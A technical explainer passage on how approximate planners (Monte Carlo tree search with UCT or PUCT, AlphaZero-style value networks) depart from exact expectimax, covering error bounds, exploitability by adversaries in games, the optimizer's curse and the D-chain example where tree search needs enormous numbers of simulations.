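# How planners that use truncated search and learned value functions can be exploited

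## What does exact expectimax compute, and what do practical planners leave out?

A planner is a program, such as a chess engine or a car's navigation system, that chooses its actions by working out where they would lead. To compare courses of action, it needs a model of its surroundings that gives the probability of each next observation after each possible action.

Expectimax follows every possible future up to some horizon, taking the best option where the planner has a choice and averaging over the outcomes where it doesn't. No machine can do this for large problems, so game programs have always searched a small part of the tree of futures and estimated the value of the rest. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) traces this pairing of a search function with an evaluation function to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used this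 design. Both parts have since changed. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples lines of play instead of going through all of them, was introduced in 2006. Ten years later, DeepMind's program AlphaGo combined it with neural networks and beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

Programs of this kind play better than any human, but they do not compute expectimax. An opponent, an environment or even a hypothesis among the agent's own beliefs might therefore steer an approximate planner into a choice that exact planning would have rejected. How far this is possible depends on what the approximation leaves out.

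### The exact calculation

An agent acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action $a$ from a finite set $\mathcal{A}$ and receives a percept $x$ from a finite set $\mathcal{X}$; a percept is an observation together with a reward $r$. The history $h$ lists all actions and percepts so far. The model $\rho(x \mid ha)$ gives the probability of percept $x$ after history $h$ and action $a$, and the horizon $m$ is the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write expectimax as one long chain of alternating maxima and sums. The same thing in recursive form is

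$$V^m(h) = \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} \sum_{x\in\mathcal{X}} \rho(x\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r(x) + V^{m-1}(hax)\,\bigr], \qquad V^0(h)=0.$$

$V^m(h)$ is the highest total reward the agent can expect, under its model, over the next $m$ cycles. The agent takes the action that attains the outermost maximum, observes what happens, and recalculates.

For example, a traveller chooses between a hill road and a valley road, then sees either clear sky or fog, each with probability 0.5, and then chooses to continue or turn back. All the reward comes at the end.

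| First action | Percept | Press on | Turn back | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill road | clear sky | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Hill road | fog | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Valley road | clear sky | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Valley road | fog | 6 | 5 | 6 |

Each entry is an average over a last percept (the 10 might stand for an even chance of 20 or nothing). Expectimax works from the bottom up, taking the better second action in each row and then averaging the rows that share a first action. This gives $0.5\times10+0.5\times4=7$ for the hill and 6 for the valley, so the traveller takes the hill road.

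*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) points out that averaging and maximising have to alternate in the order in which things happen. If the traveller had to fix the whole plan in advance, pressing on over the hill regardless would be worth $0.5\times10+0.5\times2=6$, no better than the valley. The extra point comes from looking at the sky before deciding.

Each cycle multiplies the number of futures by the number of actions and again by the number of percepts, so the work grows as $(|\mathcal{A}|\cdot|\mathcal{X}|)^m$. The traveller has two actions and two percepts in each of two cycles, so there are 16 futures. With ten actions, ten percepts and ten cycles there are $10^{20}$, and a computer scoring a billion futures a second would need about three thousand years. Alpha-beta pruning, the classic method of chess engines, reduces the work without losing exactness, because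 it skips a branch only when that branch provably cannot change the result. In favourable cases this roughly halves the exponent, but the growth is still exponential. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports that Go has approximately $10^{170}$ decision points, and halving that exponent would still leave far too many to search.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

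MCTS adds one position to its tree per simulation. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) divides each simulation into selection, evaluation and backpropagation.

Selection starts at the current position, the root of the tree, and descends by picking one move at each level according to a formula. The descent stops at a position that the search has not visited before, or at the end of the game. Evaluation then gives the new position a number $R$. The program can get $R$ by finishing the game with random moves (a playout), from a hand-written formula, or from a neural network; if the game is over it uses the true result. Backpropagation, or backup, carries $R$ up the path and folds it into the running average $\bar{Q}$ of every position along the way:

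$$\bar{Q} \leftarrow \frac{n\bar{Q}+R}{n+1}, \qquad n \leftarrow n+1,$$

where $n$ counts the visits so far. A position with nine visits and an average of 0.60 drops to 0.54 after one simulation that ends in a loss worth 0. In a two-player game the program also flips the sign of the values at alternate levels, so that each side picks moves that are good for itself. When the time runs out, some programs play the move with the highest average. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo for chess, shogi and Go, plays the move with the most visits.

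Most of the intelligence of the search sits in the selection formula. Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, took theirs from the problem of a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to divide his coins between the best machine so far and the ones he knows too little about. Their rule is UCT. The AlphaZero family uses a variant, PUCT, which Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, set beside it:

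$$\text{UCT}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{N(a)}}, \qquad \text{PUCT}(a) = \bar{Q}(a) + C\,\pi_\theta(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}.$$

$N$ is the number of visits to the position, $N(a)$ is the number of those visits in which the search chose move $a$, $\bar{Q}(a)$ is the average result of those $N(a)$ visits, and $C$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. In both rules, the second term shrinks as the search visits a move more often. PUCT adds the factor $\pi_\theta(a)$, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.

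The factor makes a large difference. For example, in a position with 100 visits, values between 0 and 1, and $C=1$, the favourite might have 90 visits, an average value of 0.55 and a network probability of 0.70, while its rival has 10 visits, an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.05. Their UCT scores are 0.78 and 1.18, so the next simulation goes to the rival. Their PUCT scores are 0.63 and 0.55, so it goes to the favourite. UCT also tries every move at least once, whereas under PUCT an unvisited move with a network probability of 0.001 and a starting value of 0 would not overtake a favourite averaging 0.55 until the position had about 300,000 visits.

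AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), uses a single network for both policy and value. The network takes a board position and outputs a vector of move probabilities and a number $v$, the expected result of the game. Training on games that the program played against itself moved $v$ towards the results of those games and the move probabilities towards the share of visits that each move received in the search. The move probabilities are thus a fast estimate of the search's result, and $v$ is a forecast of how the game would end between two copies of the same program.

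### The four departures

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, for finite horizons, the probability of UCT choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations increases. Veness and colleagues apply this result to agents that plan over whole histories. As simulations increase, the search tree grows into the full expectimax tree, and the method of evaluating unfinished lines stops making a difference. Tamassia and Böhmer expect that a large enough budget would also let AlphaZero's search correct any errors in its network. But real budgets are finite (AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move during training), and under a finite budget an approximate planner departs from expectimax in up to four ways. The traveller's choice shows that each of them can reverse a decision on its own.

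The search stops at a finite depth and uses an evaluator to estimate the value of what lies beyond. Suppose the traveller's search stops after the first percept, and the evaluator gives the correct value for every situation except the hill under clear sky, which it estimates at 7 instead of 10. The search then values the hill road at 5.5, so the traveller takes the valley.

The search is also selective. If it never tries continuing over the hill under clear sky, it values that situation at 0, the value of turning back, and the value of the hill road falls to 2. AlphaZero relies heavily on this selectivity. Silver and colleagues report that it searched 80 thousand chess positions a second, while Stockfish, the strongest conventional engine of the time, searched 70 million. Plaat recalls that programmers of his generation had learned to try every move, since a harmless-looking one can begin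 a deep attack, and that MCTS unsettled them because it skips moves on purpose. Learned systems can also miss moves this way. In a Go agent that Timbers and colleagues trained, the policy network gave passing such a low probability that the move stayed out of the search tree until the very end of the game.

The search samples percepts at chance nodes instead of weighing all of them. Two samples of the hill road will both show fog one time in four. The hill road's estimated value is then 4, and the planner again chooses the valley.

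Finally, the search backs up averages where expectimax takes maxima. If it divides its visits equally between pressing on and turning back, the hill road averages 4 and the valley road 5.5, which ranks them in the wrong order. The error shrinks as more visits go to the better action, and in this example the order becomes correct once that action gets more than 80% of them. An older method, the sparse sampling of Kearns and colleagues, kept the maximum at the agent's own choices, so a planner can sample without averaging there. However, Silver and colleagues argue that a neural evaluator makes scattered errors, which tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree, whereas a strict minimax search carries the largest error to the root. On that argument, restoring the maximum in AlphaZero while keeping its network could well make it worse.

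Not every planner makes all four departures.

| Planner | Unfinished lines | Moves it examines | Chance | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expectimax | none | all | all percepts, weighted | maximum |
| Stockfish (2016) | hand-written evaluation | most, with heuristic cuts | none in chess | minimax |
| Agent of Veness and colleagues | random playouts | chosen by UCT | sampled percepts | average |
| AlphaZero | value network | chosen by PUCT | none in chess or Go | average |

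Chess and Go have no chance events, and AlphaZero uses no random playouts, so sampling error cannot explain its blunders. They must come from the value network, the moves the search skipped, or the way the search averages values.

### The same model, a different planner

An agent can also fail because its model is wrong. Veness and colleagues use separate notation for the true environment and the agent's model of it, which is often only an approximation. Expectimax does not protect against errors in the model. If the traveller's model gives the hill road a 50% chance of clear sky but the fog never lifts, exact planning chooses the hill and gets 4 instead of the 6 available in the valley.

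A fair test of approximation therefore holds the model constant and changes only the planner. The quantity to measure is the planning error, the shortfall in value, under the agent's own model, of the chosen plan against the best plan:

$$\text{planning error} = V^m(h) - V^m_{\hat\pi}(h),$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the policy that the approximate planner follows and $V^m_{\hat\pi}(h)$ is what that policy earns in expectation under the same model. It is never negative, and for exact expectimax it is zero. In each of the four mishaps above the traveller took the valley road, worth 6 at best, in place of the hill road, worth 7. The planning error was at least 1.

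Planning errors and model errors can be hard to tell apart in practice. Tamassia and Böhmer trained an AlphaZero agent on small grid mazes and then moved the holes in the walls. The search simulated the new maze correctly, but the network's value estimates still reflected the old one. They describe how a search in this position can spend many simulations trying to pass through a hole that is now closed, because each failed attempt lowers the estimate only slightly. This is a planning error, since expectimax with the same simulator would take another route. If the simulator had also shown the hole as open, expectimax would have tried to go through it too, and the failure would not have been due to approximation.

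### Minimax, best responses and exploitability

The expectimax formula treats an opponent as part of the environment, not as a separate player. The model $\rho$ assigns probabilities to the opponent's moves, and the values expectimax computes in a game depend on those probabilities.

If the model contains the opponent's actual policy, expectimax computes a best response, the policy that does best against that particular player. Timbers and colleagues use this by fixing one player's policy, which turns the game into a single-agent problem whose optimal solution is the best response. If the model assumes the opponent always chooses whatever is worst for the agent, the sum over percepts reduces to a minimum and expectimax becomes minimax. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* derives this for an agent that knows its environment, and adds that minimax is optimal only when both players are rational.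 An agent can do better by deviating from minimax against a player whose mistakes are predictable.

In the traveller's table, if an enemy controls the weather, the hill road guarantees only 4 and the valley road guarantees 6, so minimax chooses the valley. If the weather is known to be always clear, the best response is the hill road, which yields 10.

In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, a minimax policy guarantees its owner at least a fixed expected result, the value of the game $v^*$, whoever sits opposite. Exploitability measures how far a fixed policy $\pi$ falls short of that guarantee:

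$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\pi'} v(\pi,\pi').$$

Here $v(\pi,\pi')$ is the expected result for the player using $\pi$ when the opponent plays $\pi'$. *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) defines exploitability equivalently from the opponent's side, as the opponent's best-response payoff minus the opponent's equilibrium payoff. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the uniformly random policy has an exploitability of 0 and the policy of always playing rock has an exploitability of 1. Yet the random player only breaks even against the rock player in the long run. A policy that nobody can exploit may be poor at exploiting others, so ordinary matches reveal little about exploitability.

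Timbers and colleagues tested a weak agent, trained by standard reinforcement learning, in Leduc poker, a miniature form of the game. A near-equilibrium player won about 30% of what a perfect exploiter could have won against the agent. An adversary trained specifically against the agent, using tree search with access to its policy, won 93% of that maximum. In games as large as Go, nobody can compute the exact best response, but a trained adversary of this kind gives a lower bound on how exploitable the victim (the fixed agent under attack) is. If the adversary fails, a better one might still succeed.

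Exploitability can be a poor measure of skill because it depends only on the worst case. A superb chess program with a single losing line that an opponent can force is exactly as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move. Timbers and colleagues suggest also asking how much training the adversary needed. That seems right, and it matters for safety too, since the threat a flaw poses depends partly on how long it takes to find.

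AlphaZero's play should be compared with minimax, even when it loses to an unusual opponent. Its search looks for the opponent's best replies, and a search of this type settles on the minimax move as the number of simulations increases. The only model it needs is the rules of the game, which AlphaZero has exactly. The value network learned from games between copies of the program, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the agent as modelling the opponent by its own policy with the roles reversed, a form of training that it warns can result in overfitting. But the search does not take that policy as given, so the loss is not a mistake about the opponent that exact planning would share. When a Go program does worse than the value of the game, as some superhuman programs have against specially trained adversaries, the shortfall comes from approximation.

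### Where the steering could come from

An opponent is the most obvious source of steering, because it can choose its moves based on how the victim plays. If the victim's policy is fixed, the opponent can play against it thousands of times, keep the strategies that work, and lead the game towards positions where the value network is wrong or the policy network has pruned the refutation. Exploitability is the appropriate measure here.

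An environment has no goals, but it can still be laid out so that the best action looks bad until just beyond the point where the search stops, or so that a move the search rarely tries leads to disaster. The planner may miss these outcomes even with a perfect model of the environment. Because no other player gains from the mistake, the appropriate measure is planning error.

The remaining source lies within the agent. An agent that is unsure what its environment is like can plan with a mixture of hypotheses,

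$$\xi(x\mid ha) = \sum_{\rho} w_\rho(h)\,\rho(x\mid ha),$$

where the posterior weight $w_\rho(h)$ is the share of belief that hypothesis $\rho$ holds after the evidence in $h$. Veness and colleagues prove that a mixture of environment models is itself an environment model, so expectimax runs on it unchanged. AIXI, the idealised agent that their program approximates, does this with a universal mixture over all computable environments. A hypothesis in the mixture then affects the agent's choices through what it predicts, whether or not it is true.

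This kind of influence is not in itself an error. If the traveller gives a posterior weight of 1% to a hypothesis in which the valley road ends at a treasure worth 1,000, and nothing else changes, the valley road is now worth $0.99\times6+0.01\times1000=15.94$, and exact expectimax takes it. If that choice seems foolish, the problem is the prior or the use of expected value, and a better planner would not fix it. An approximate planner makes an error of its own only if a hypothesis changes its choice to a plan that the exact sum, with the same weights, would have ranked lower.

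## How does an error in the value function become a wrong decision?

An error in the evaluator matters only if it changes a choice. If the traveller's evaluator had valued the clear hill at 9 instead of 10, the traveller would still have chosen the hill road, but it valued the hill at 7, so the traveller did not. Reinforcement learning theory gives an upper bound on the planning error that such mistakes can cause when a planner searches a fixed number of steps exactly and then relies on its evaluator.

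The theory mostly deals with tasks that have no fixed end, and it keeps the totals finite by discounting. A reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value, where the discount $\gamma$ is a little below 1. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can collect more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, which is 100 for $\gamma=0.99$. A state $s$ stands for everything in the history that matters for the future. $V^*(s)$ is its exact value, $\hat V(s)$ is the evaluator's estimate, and $e$ is the largest gap between the two over all states:

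$$e=\max_s\,\bigl|\hat V(s)-V^*(s)\bigr|.$$

### From one backup to a whole policy

One step of exact search turns a value function $V$ into a new one, $TV$:

$$(TV)(s)=\max_a\Bigl\{r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')\Bigr\}.$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. Applying $T$ to the evaluator $d$ times gives the root value of an expectimax tree of depth $d$ with $\hat V$ at its leaves.

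$T$ is a contraction, meaning that if two value functions $V_1$ and $V_2$ differ by at most some amount in every state, then $TV_1$ and $TV_2$ differ by at most $\gamma$ times that amount. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), which credits the resulting convergence bound to Denardo (1967), proves this by using the action that is best under $V_1$ for both value functions. Some other action may be better under $V_2$, so this never understates the amount by which $TV_1$ exceeds $TV_2$. Because the action is the same, the rewards cancel, leaving $\gamma$ times a weighted average of the differences between $V_1$ and $V_2$, and an average cannot exceed the largest of its terms. Exchanging $V_1$ and $V_2$ gives the same bound on the amount by which $TV_2$ exceeds $TV_1$.

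$V^*$ is the one function that $T$ leaves unchanged, so each step of exact search shrinks the evaluator's largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. A planner that searches $d$ steps therefore compares its actions using figures that are off by at most $\gamma^d e$. At worst it overrates the action it picks by that much and underrates the best action by just as much, which makes its choice worse by $2\gamma^d e$. The same can happen one step later, with one more discount, so the total loss $L$ satisfies $L\le 2\gamma^d e+\gamma L$, and

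$$L\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma^d e}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $d=1$, this is the bound for a greedy planner, which looks one step ahead. Singh and Yee (1994) derived it in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, slightly tightening a 1987 result by Bertsekas. They took it as a partial justification for using approximate value functions, since a small error can cause only a limited loss in performance.

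A planner can lose as much as the greedy bound allows. Suppose an agent can either stop, with a reward of 0, or continue for one more step, with a reward of $-2\gamma e$. It can always stop later, so the stopped and continuing states both have a true value of 0. If the evaluator values the stopped state at $-e$ and the continuing state at $+e$, stopping looks worth $-\gamma e$ and continuing looks worth $-2\gamma e+\gamma e$, which is the same. A planner that breaks the tie by continuing will do so at every step, for a total discounted loss of $2\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$.

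For $e=0.1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and ten steps of search, the bound is about 18 on a scale of 100, which is large given that the evaluator's worst error is a thousandth of the scale. A greedy planner with the same evaluator has a bound of 19.8, so nine more steps of exact search lower the bound by less than two points, while the computation required grows exponentially with depth. Getting the bound below 1 would take about 300 steps. Deeper search lowers the bound faster when future rewards are discounted more heavily. At $\gamma=0.9$, where the scale is 10, the bound is 1.8 for the greedy planner and 0.7 for ten steps of search.

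All of this assumes that the planner searches its $d$ steps perfectly. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a bound with a separate term for search error, which is not multiplied by $\gamma^d$. Mistakes that MCTS makes near the root, by pruning or by sampling too little, are therefore not discounted, and they can happen even with a perfect evaluator. The bound also divides by $1-\gamma^d$ instead of $1-\gamma$. The argument above yields the same denominator for a planner that carries out all $d$ steps before planning again, because it relies on the evaluator only once every $d$ steps. In the example, the evaluator's part of the bound would fall from 18 to 1.9.

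Errors in the model would also add to the loss. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) includes them in the greedy bound as extra terms, which are zero when the model is exact.

### Games without a discount

In Go a win is worth the same after 300 moves as after 100, so $\gamma=1$. The factor $\gamma^d$ then stays at 1 however deep the search goes, the denominator is zero, and the bound is infinite for any error. According to *Topics in Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2022), the exact theory holds without exceptions for discounted problems with bounded costs, but undiscounted problems, which typically rely on a final state where costs stop, behave well only under further assumptions.

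Every game of Go ends, so we can bound the total loss by counting the program's moves. If each move can lose up to $2e$ in value, a program that makes $N$ moves loses at most $2eN$. If a loss scores $-1$, a win scores $1$ and the error $e$ is 0.1, this bound reaches 2, the full difference between losing and winning, after ten moves.

*Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (Efroni, Ghavamzadeh and Mannor, 2019) studies a planner that always searches as far as the next of several evenly spaced checkpoints. Value errors then enter only at the checkpoints, and the loss is at most twice the largest value error times the number of stretches between checkpoints. For 200 steps with a checkpoint every ten and a largest error of 0.1, this bound is 4. That is a useful guarantee in the paper's setting, where each step can give a reward of up to 1 and the total can reach 200. In Go, where the result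 is the only reward, a player can lose at most 2, so a bound of 4 guarantees nothing.

A Go program can be strong even when the bound guarantees nothing. The evidence for its strength then comes from games rather than a proof, and it covers only the positions that came up in those games.

### Largest error and average error

The bound depends on the largest error over all states, but training minimises an average error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* gives the value part of the loss for AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, as $(z-v)^2$. Here $v$ is the network's forecast for a position and $z$ is the result, $-1$ or $1$, of the self-play game the position came from.

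Suppose the network is off by the full 2 points in one position out of a million and perfect everywhere else. Then $e$ is 2, its largest possible value, but the error adds only four millionths to the average loss. Nobody would notice this increase, because in a balanced position even the perfect forecast of 0 misses the result by a whole point.

A network can also fit its training data perfectly and still have a large $e$. If both sides in self-play overlook the same winning reply, their games keep ending with the wrong result, and the network learns to predict that result instead of the position's true value.

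Errors can also build up during training. For methods that alternate between evaluating a policy and improving it, *TD-M(PC)$^2$* (2025) quotes a worst-case loss of $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the evaluation error. At $\gamma=0.99$, that is 19,800 times the error, compared with 198 times for a greedy planner using a value function that has finished training.

Some guarantees are based on averages. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) measures the error of each improvement step as an average over one distribution of states, and the final loss as an average over a distribution of interest. Such results need some limit on the mismatch between the states in training and the states in use. If play visits every state at most $C$ times as often as training did, the average error in play is at most $C$ times the average error in training. Against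 opponents who resemble the program, $C$ should be modest, so the average error in training is a fair guide to the error in play.

An opponent who can choose the states can make $C$ arbitrarily large. In games of 200 positions, ordinary play would reach a one-in-a-million flaw about once every 5,000 games, but an opponent who knows where the flaw is and can force the game there reaches it every time. If training never visited that position, $C$ is infinite, and we can't infer anything about the error there from the average error.

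*The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks* (Heger, 1996) extended the analysis of this loss from chance to worst-case outcomes. The swap argument works for an opponent's minimum as well as the agent's maximum, so exact minimax does not enlarge an evaluator's error on its way up the tree. The danger from an opponent is that he can choose which errors enter the tree.

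### The optimizer's curse

A planner that picks the highest of many noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high, even without an opponent to exploit its errors. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

Suppose 1,000 leaves are equally good, and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator is unbiased on each leaf, but it overrates the leaf it scores highest by about 3.2 on average. This average error is 1.5 for ten leaves, 2.5 for a hundred and 4.9 for a million, growing roughly as $\sqrt{2\ln n}$ for $n$ leaves.

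When all the leaves are equally good, choosing an overestimated one gives a worse result than predicted, but no other choice would have done better. The choice is wrong when a better leaf was available. If one leaf is truly worth 3 points more than the rest and the evaluator rates it correctly, an overestimated leaf still beats it about 1% of the time when there are ten ordinary leaves, and about 74% of the time when there are 1,000. Searching more leaves therefore makes the planner more likely to lose those 3 points.

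*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for planners whose transition model is inexact. The loss is at most the gap between the best possible plan and the best plan in the set the planner considers, plus twice the model's largest error about any plan in that set. Enlarging the set can only lower the first term and can only raise the second. When the model comes from a limited sample of experience, the paper's bound on the second term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of plans, the same slow growth as in the leaves example.

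The result concerns errors in the model, not in the value function, so it applies here only by analogy. The analogy seems close, though, because in both cases the planner picks the option with the highest estimate, and that estimate is disproportionately likely to be wrong.

The numbers above hold only if the errors are independent, but a neural network usually makes similar errors in similar positions. If it overrates all the leaves by the same amount, their order doesn't change and the search still picks the same move. If it overrates every leaf below one move by enough, the search picks that move however many leaves it examines.

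### Averaging against maximising

Backing up the average of the leaf values instead of the maximum avoids part of the curse. The mean of 1,000 independent standard normal errors has a standard deviation of only about 0.03, whereas their maximum is about 3.2. This supports the AlphaZero paper's argument for averaging. The argument holds when errors are independent across a subtree whose positions have roughly the same true value, because the average is then close to that value and the maximum is not. It fails when the network makes the same error on a whole class of positions, because averaging doesn't cancel a shared error.

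Averaging is also harmful when the true values within a subtree differ sharply. Suppose a move leaves the opponent 30 replies. After 29 of them the program's value is 0.8, but the remaining reply wins for the opponent, so its value to the program is $-1$. The minimax value of the move is therefore $-1$, but an equal average over the replies is 0.74, which makes the move look excellent.

Once MCTS finds the refutation, it visits that reply more often and so gives it more weight in the average, but this takes time. If a fraction $f$ of the visits goes to the refutation, the average is $0.8-1.8f$, so the move looks better than a safe alternative worth 0 until the refutation has more than 44% of the visits. If the search discovers the refutation after 1,000 visits to the other replies, it needs another 800 visits to the refutation before the average reaches zero. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations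 for each move, so this one correction would use half of them.

Minimax would reject the move after evaluating the refutation once, provided the evaluator scored it correctly. But it would reject a good move just as quickly if the evaluator mistakenly gave $-1$ to one harmless reply. The better backup therefore depends on whether an extreme value in the tree is more likely to be a real tactic or an evaluator error. Averaging is easier to justify in quiet positions, and it works worst in positions an opponent has prepared, because there one should expect a single line to decide the game.

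### What deeper search gains

In practice, search also removes many errors. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaZero plays much better with search than its trained network does alone, and attributes this to long lookahead, which corrects for the network's inevitable imperfections. Lookahead can also help during training. *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that each round of training multiplies the error by a factor, part of which shrinks exponentially as lookahead gets deeper.

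When the search reaches the end of the game, it uses the true result instead of the evaluator's estimate. Without a discount factor, this is the only benefit of searching deeper that appears in the bound's derivation. Deeper positions may also be easier to evaluate, but that depends on the game and the network.

Searching deeper discounts leaf errors more, but it also worsens the optimizer's curse. Suppose a single agent has the same number of moves at every level, all leaves are equally good, and their errors are independent. The number of leaves grows exponentially with depth $d$, so the overestimate of the leaf the search selects grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, while discounting multiplies it by $\gamma^d$. For $\gamma=0.99$, the product rises until a depth of about 50 and then falls. For $\gamma=1$, it keeps rising slowly until the search begins to reach true outcomes. The overestimate is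 smaller in real trees, where errors are correlated and leaves are not all equally good, but the calculation suggests that searching a few steps deeper need not make the root estimate more accurate.

Searching deeper can also give no benefit until the horizon passes a threshold. Bagatella and Martius (2023), in *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, study agents that have to reach a goal and earn a reward only there. Under their assumptions, the true value function has no peaks away from the goal, but learned ones do, and an agent that climbs the estimates can get stuck on a false peak. They define the depth of a peak as the largest number of steps within which every other reachable state has a lower estimate. If the model and the optimisation are exact and the agent can stay where it is, a planner on a peak of depth $k$ cannot escape when its horizon is $k$ or less.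 A horizon longer than the depth of the deepest peak guarantees that the planner reaches a state with a higher estimate, but that state's true value may be no higher.

In Bagatella and Martius's four simulated tasks, planning several steps ahead mostly did better than following a policy network, which amounts to planning with a horizon of one. Planning still failed in a large maze and in a task that required pressing buttons in the right order, where false peaks in the value function extended beyond the planner's horizon. Replacing the long-range value estimates with chains of short-range ones significantly raised success rates in both tasks, with the search depth unchanged.

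## Which environments defeat tree search even when its model is perfect?

MCTS skips parts of the tree, so it can miss the best action even with an exact model and a perfect evaluator. Kocsis and Szepesvári's convergence result rules this out only in the limit, and in some environments convergence takes so long that trying every path would be quicker.

### The D-chain

*Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) describes one such environment, the D-chain. An agent makes up to $D$ choices in a row, each time either leaving the chain with a reward or continuing. Leaving at the first choice gives a reward of $1-1/D$, leaving at the second gives $1-2/D$, and so on down to 0 at the last. Continuing all $D$ times gives 1. The environment is deterministic and has no opponent, so an exact planner only has to compare the rewards. Even if it treats the chain as a full binary tree,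 it has just $2^D$ leaves to check.

For $D=16$, the reward for exiting the chain falls with each step, from 0.94 to 0.88 to 0.81 and so on, with no sign of the reward of 1 at the end. At every step, exiting has given a higher reward than anything the search has found by continuing. The exploration bonus eventually makes the search continue, but one step later it again chooses the exit.

Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the original proof and extended it to PUCT, AlphaZero's selection rule. They assume that the policy network gives both actions a probability of one half. Let $m_d$ be the number of simulations that have continued at least $d$ times, and $m'_d$ the number that left at choice $d$. Write $Q_d$ and $Q'_d$ for the average rewards of those two groups, and $c$ for half the PUCT constant. Now take the first simulation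 that reaches the end of the chain. At every choice it preferred continuing to leaving, so

$$Q_d + c\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d+1}\;\ge\; Q'_d + c\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m'_d+1}.$$

The exit at choice $d$ always pays $1-d/D$, so that is its average. No earlier simulation that continued past it has earned more than the next exit pays, so $Q_d$ is at most $1-(d+1)/D$. The exit is therefore ahead by at least $1/D$, and the bonus for continuing has to make up the difference:

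$$c\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m_d+1}\;\ge\;\frac1D + c\,\frac{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}}{m'_d+1}.$$

Dropping the last term and rearranging gives

$$m_{d-1}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{m_d}{cD}\right)^2.$$

The number of visits each node needs is thus roughly the square of the number the next node needs, divided by a constant. Repeated squaring produces doubly exponential growth, but only once $m_d$ exceeds $(cD)^2$. Near the end of the chain, the counts are too small for the recursion to guarantee growth. The 2007 proof mistakenly starts the squaring there, from a count of 2.

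Orseau and Munos fill the gap with the term that the rearrangement dropped. Because the exit is ahead, the search must have visited it more often than the continuing branch, so $m_{d-1}$ is at least twice $m_d$. Counting back from the end gives $m_d\ge 2^{D-d}$. The doubling carries the counts up to the point where the squaring takes over. The number $T$ of simulations before the search first sees the final prize then satisfies

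$$T\;\ge\;2^{\,2^{\hat d}},\qquad \hat d=\bigl\lfloor D-1-2\log_2(cD)\bigr\rfloor .$$

With $c=2$ and $D=16$, the product $cD$ is 32 and $\hat d$ is 5, so the search needs at least $2^{32}$ simulations, about 4.3 billion. This formula understates the requirement. Eleven doublings give 2,048 visits to the node at depth 5, and the recursion then requires at least 4,096, 16,384, 262,144 and 67 million visits at depths 4 to 1, and 4.4 trillion at the root. Full enumeration needs only 65,536 leaves, and a planner that flipped a fair coin at each choice would find the prize once in that many attempts on average.

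(The numerical examples printed in the 2024 draft do not follow from its formulas. For $D=20$ and $c=2$, for instance, it gives $2^{2048}$, where the formula yields $2^{256}$.)

UCT does worse than PUCT on long chains because its bonus for a neglected action grows only with the logarithm of the parent's visits. The recursion becomes $m_{d-1}\ge\exp\bigl(m_d/(2D^2)\bigr)$, which nests exponentials. At $D=16$ only one exponential takes effect, and the bound is $e^{32}$, about 80 trillion simulations. At $D=20$ four take effect, and after the second the number already has more than 100 trillion digits.

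Coquelin and Munos also considered a variant of UCT with a faster-growing bonus, $\sqrt{\sqrt{m_{d-1}}/m_d}$. The corrected bound for this variant is again doubly exponential, though it becomes large only on longer chains. At $D=25$ the bound is only 65,536 simulations, fewer than the tree has leaves, but at $D=32$ it is $2^{1024}$.

### Making the mistake expensive

These bounds concern how long the search takes. In the original D-chain, a planner that fails loses so little reward that a user might not mind. If it takes the first exit, it gets $1-1/D$ instead of 1, so its planning error is 0.06 at $D=16$ and shrinks as the chain gets longer.

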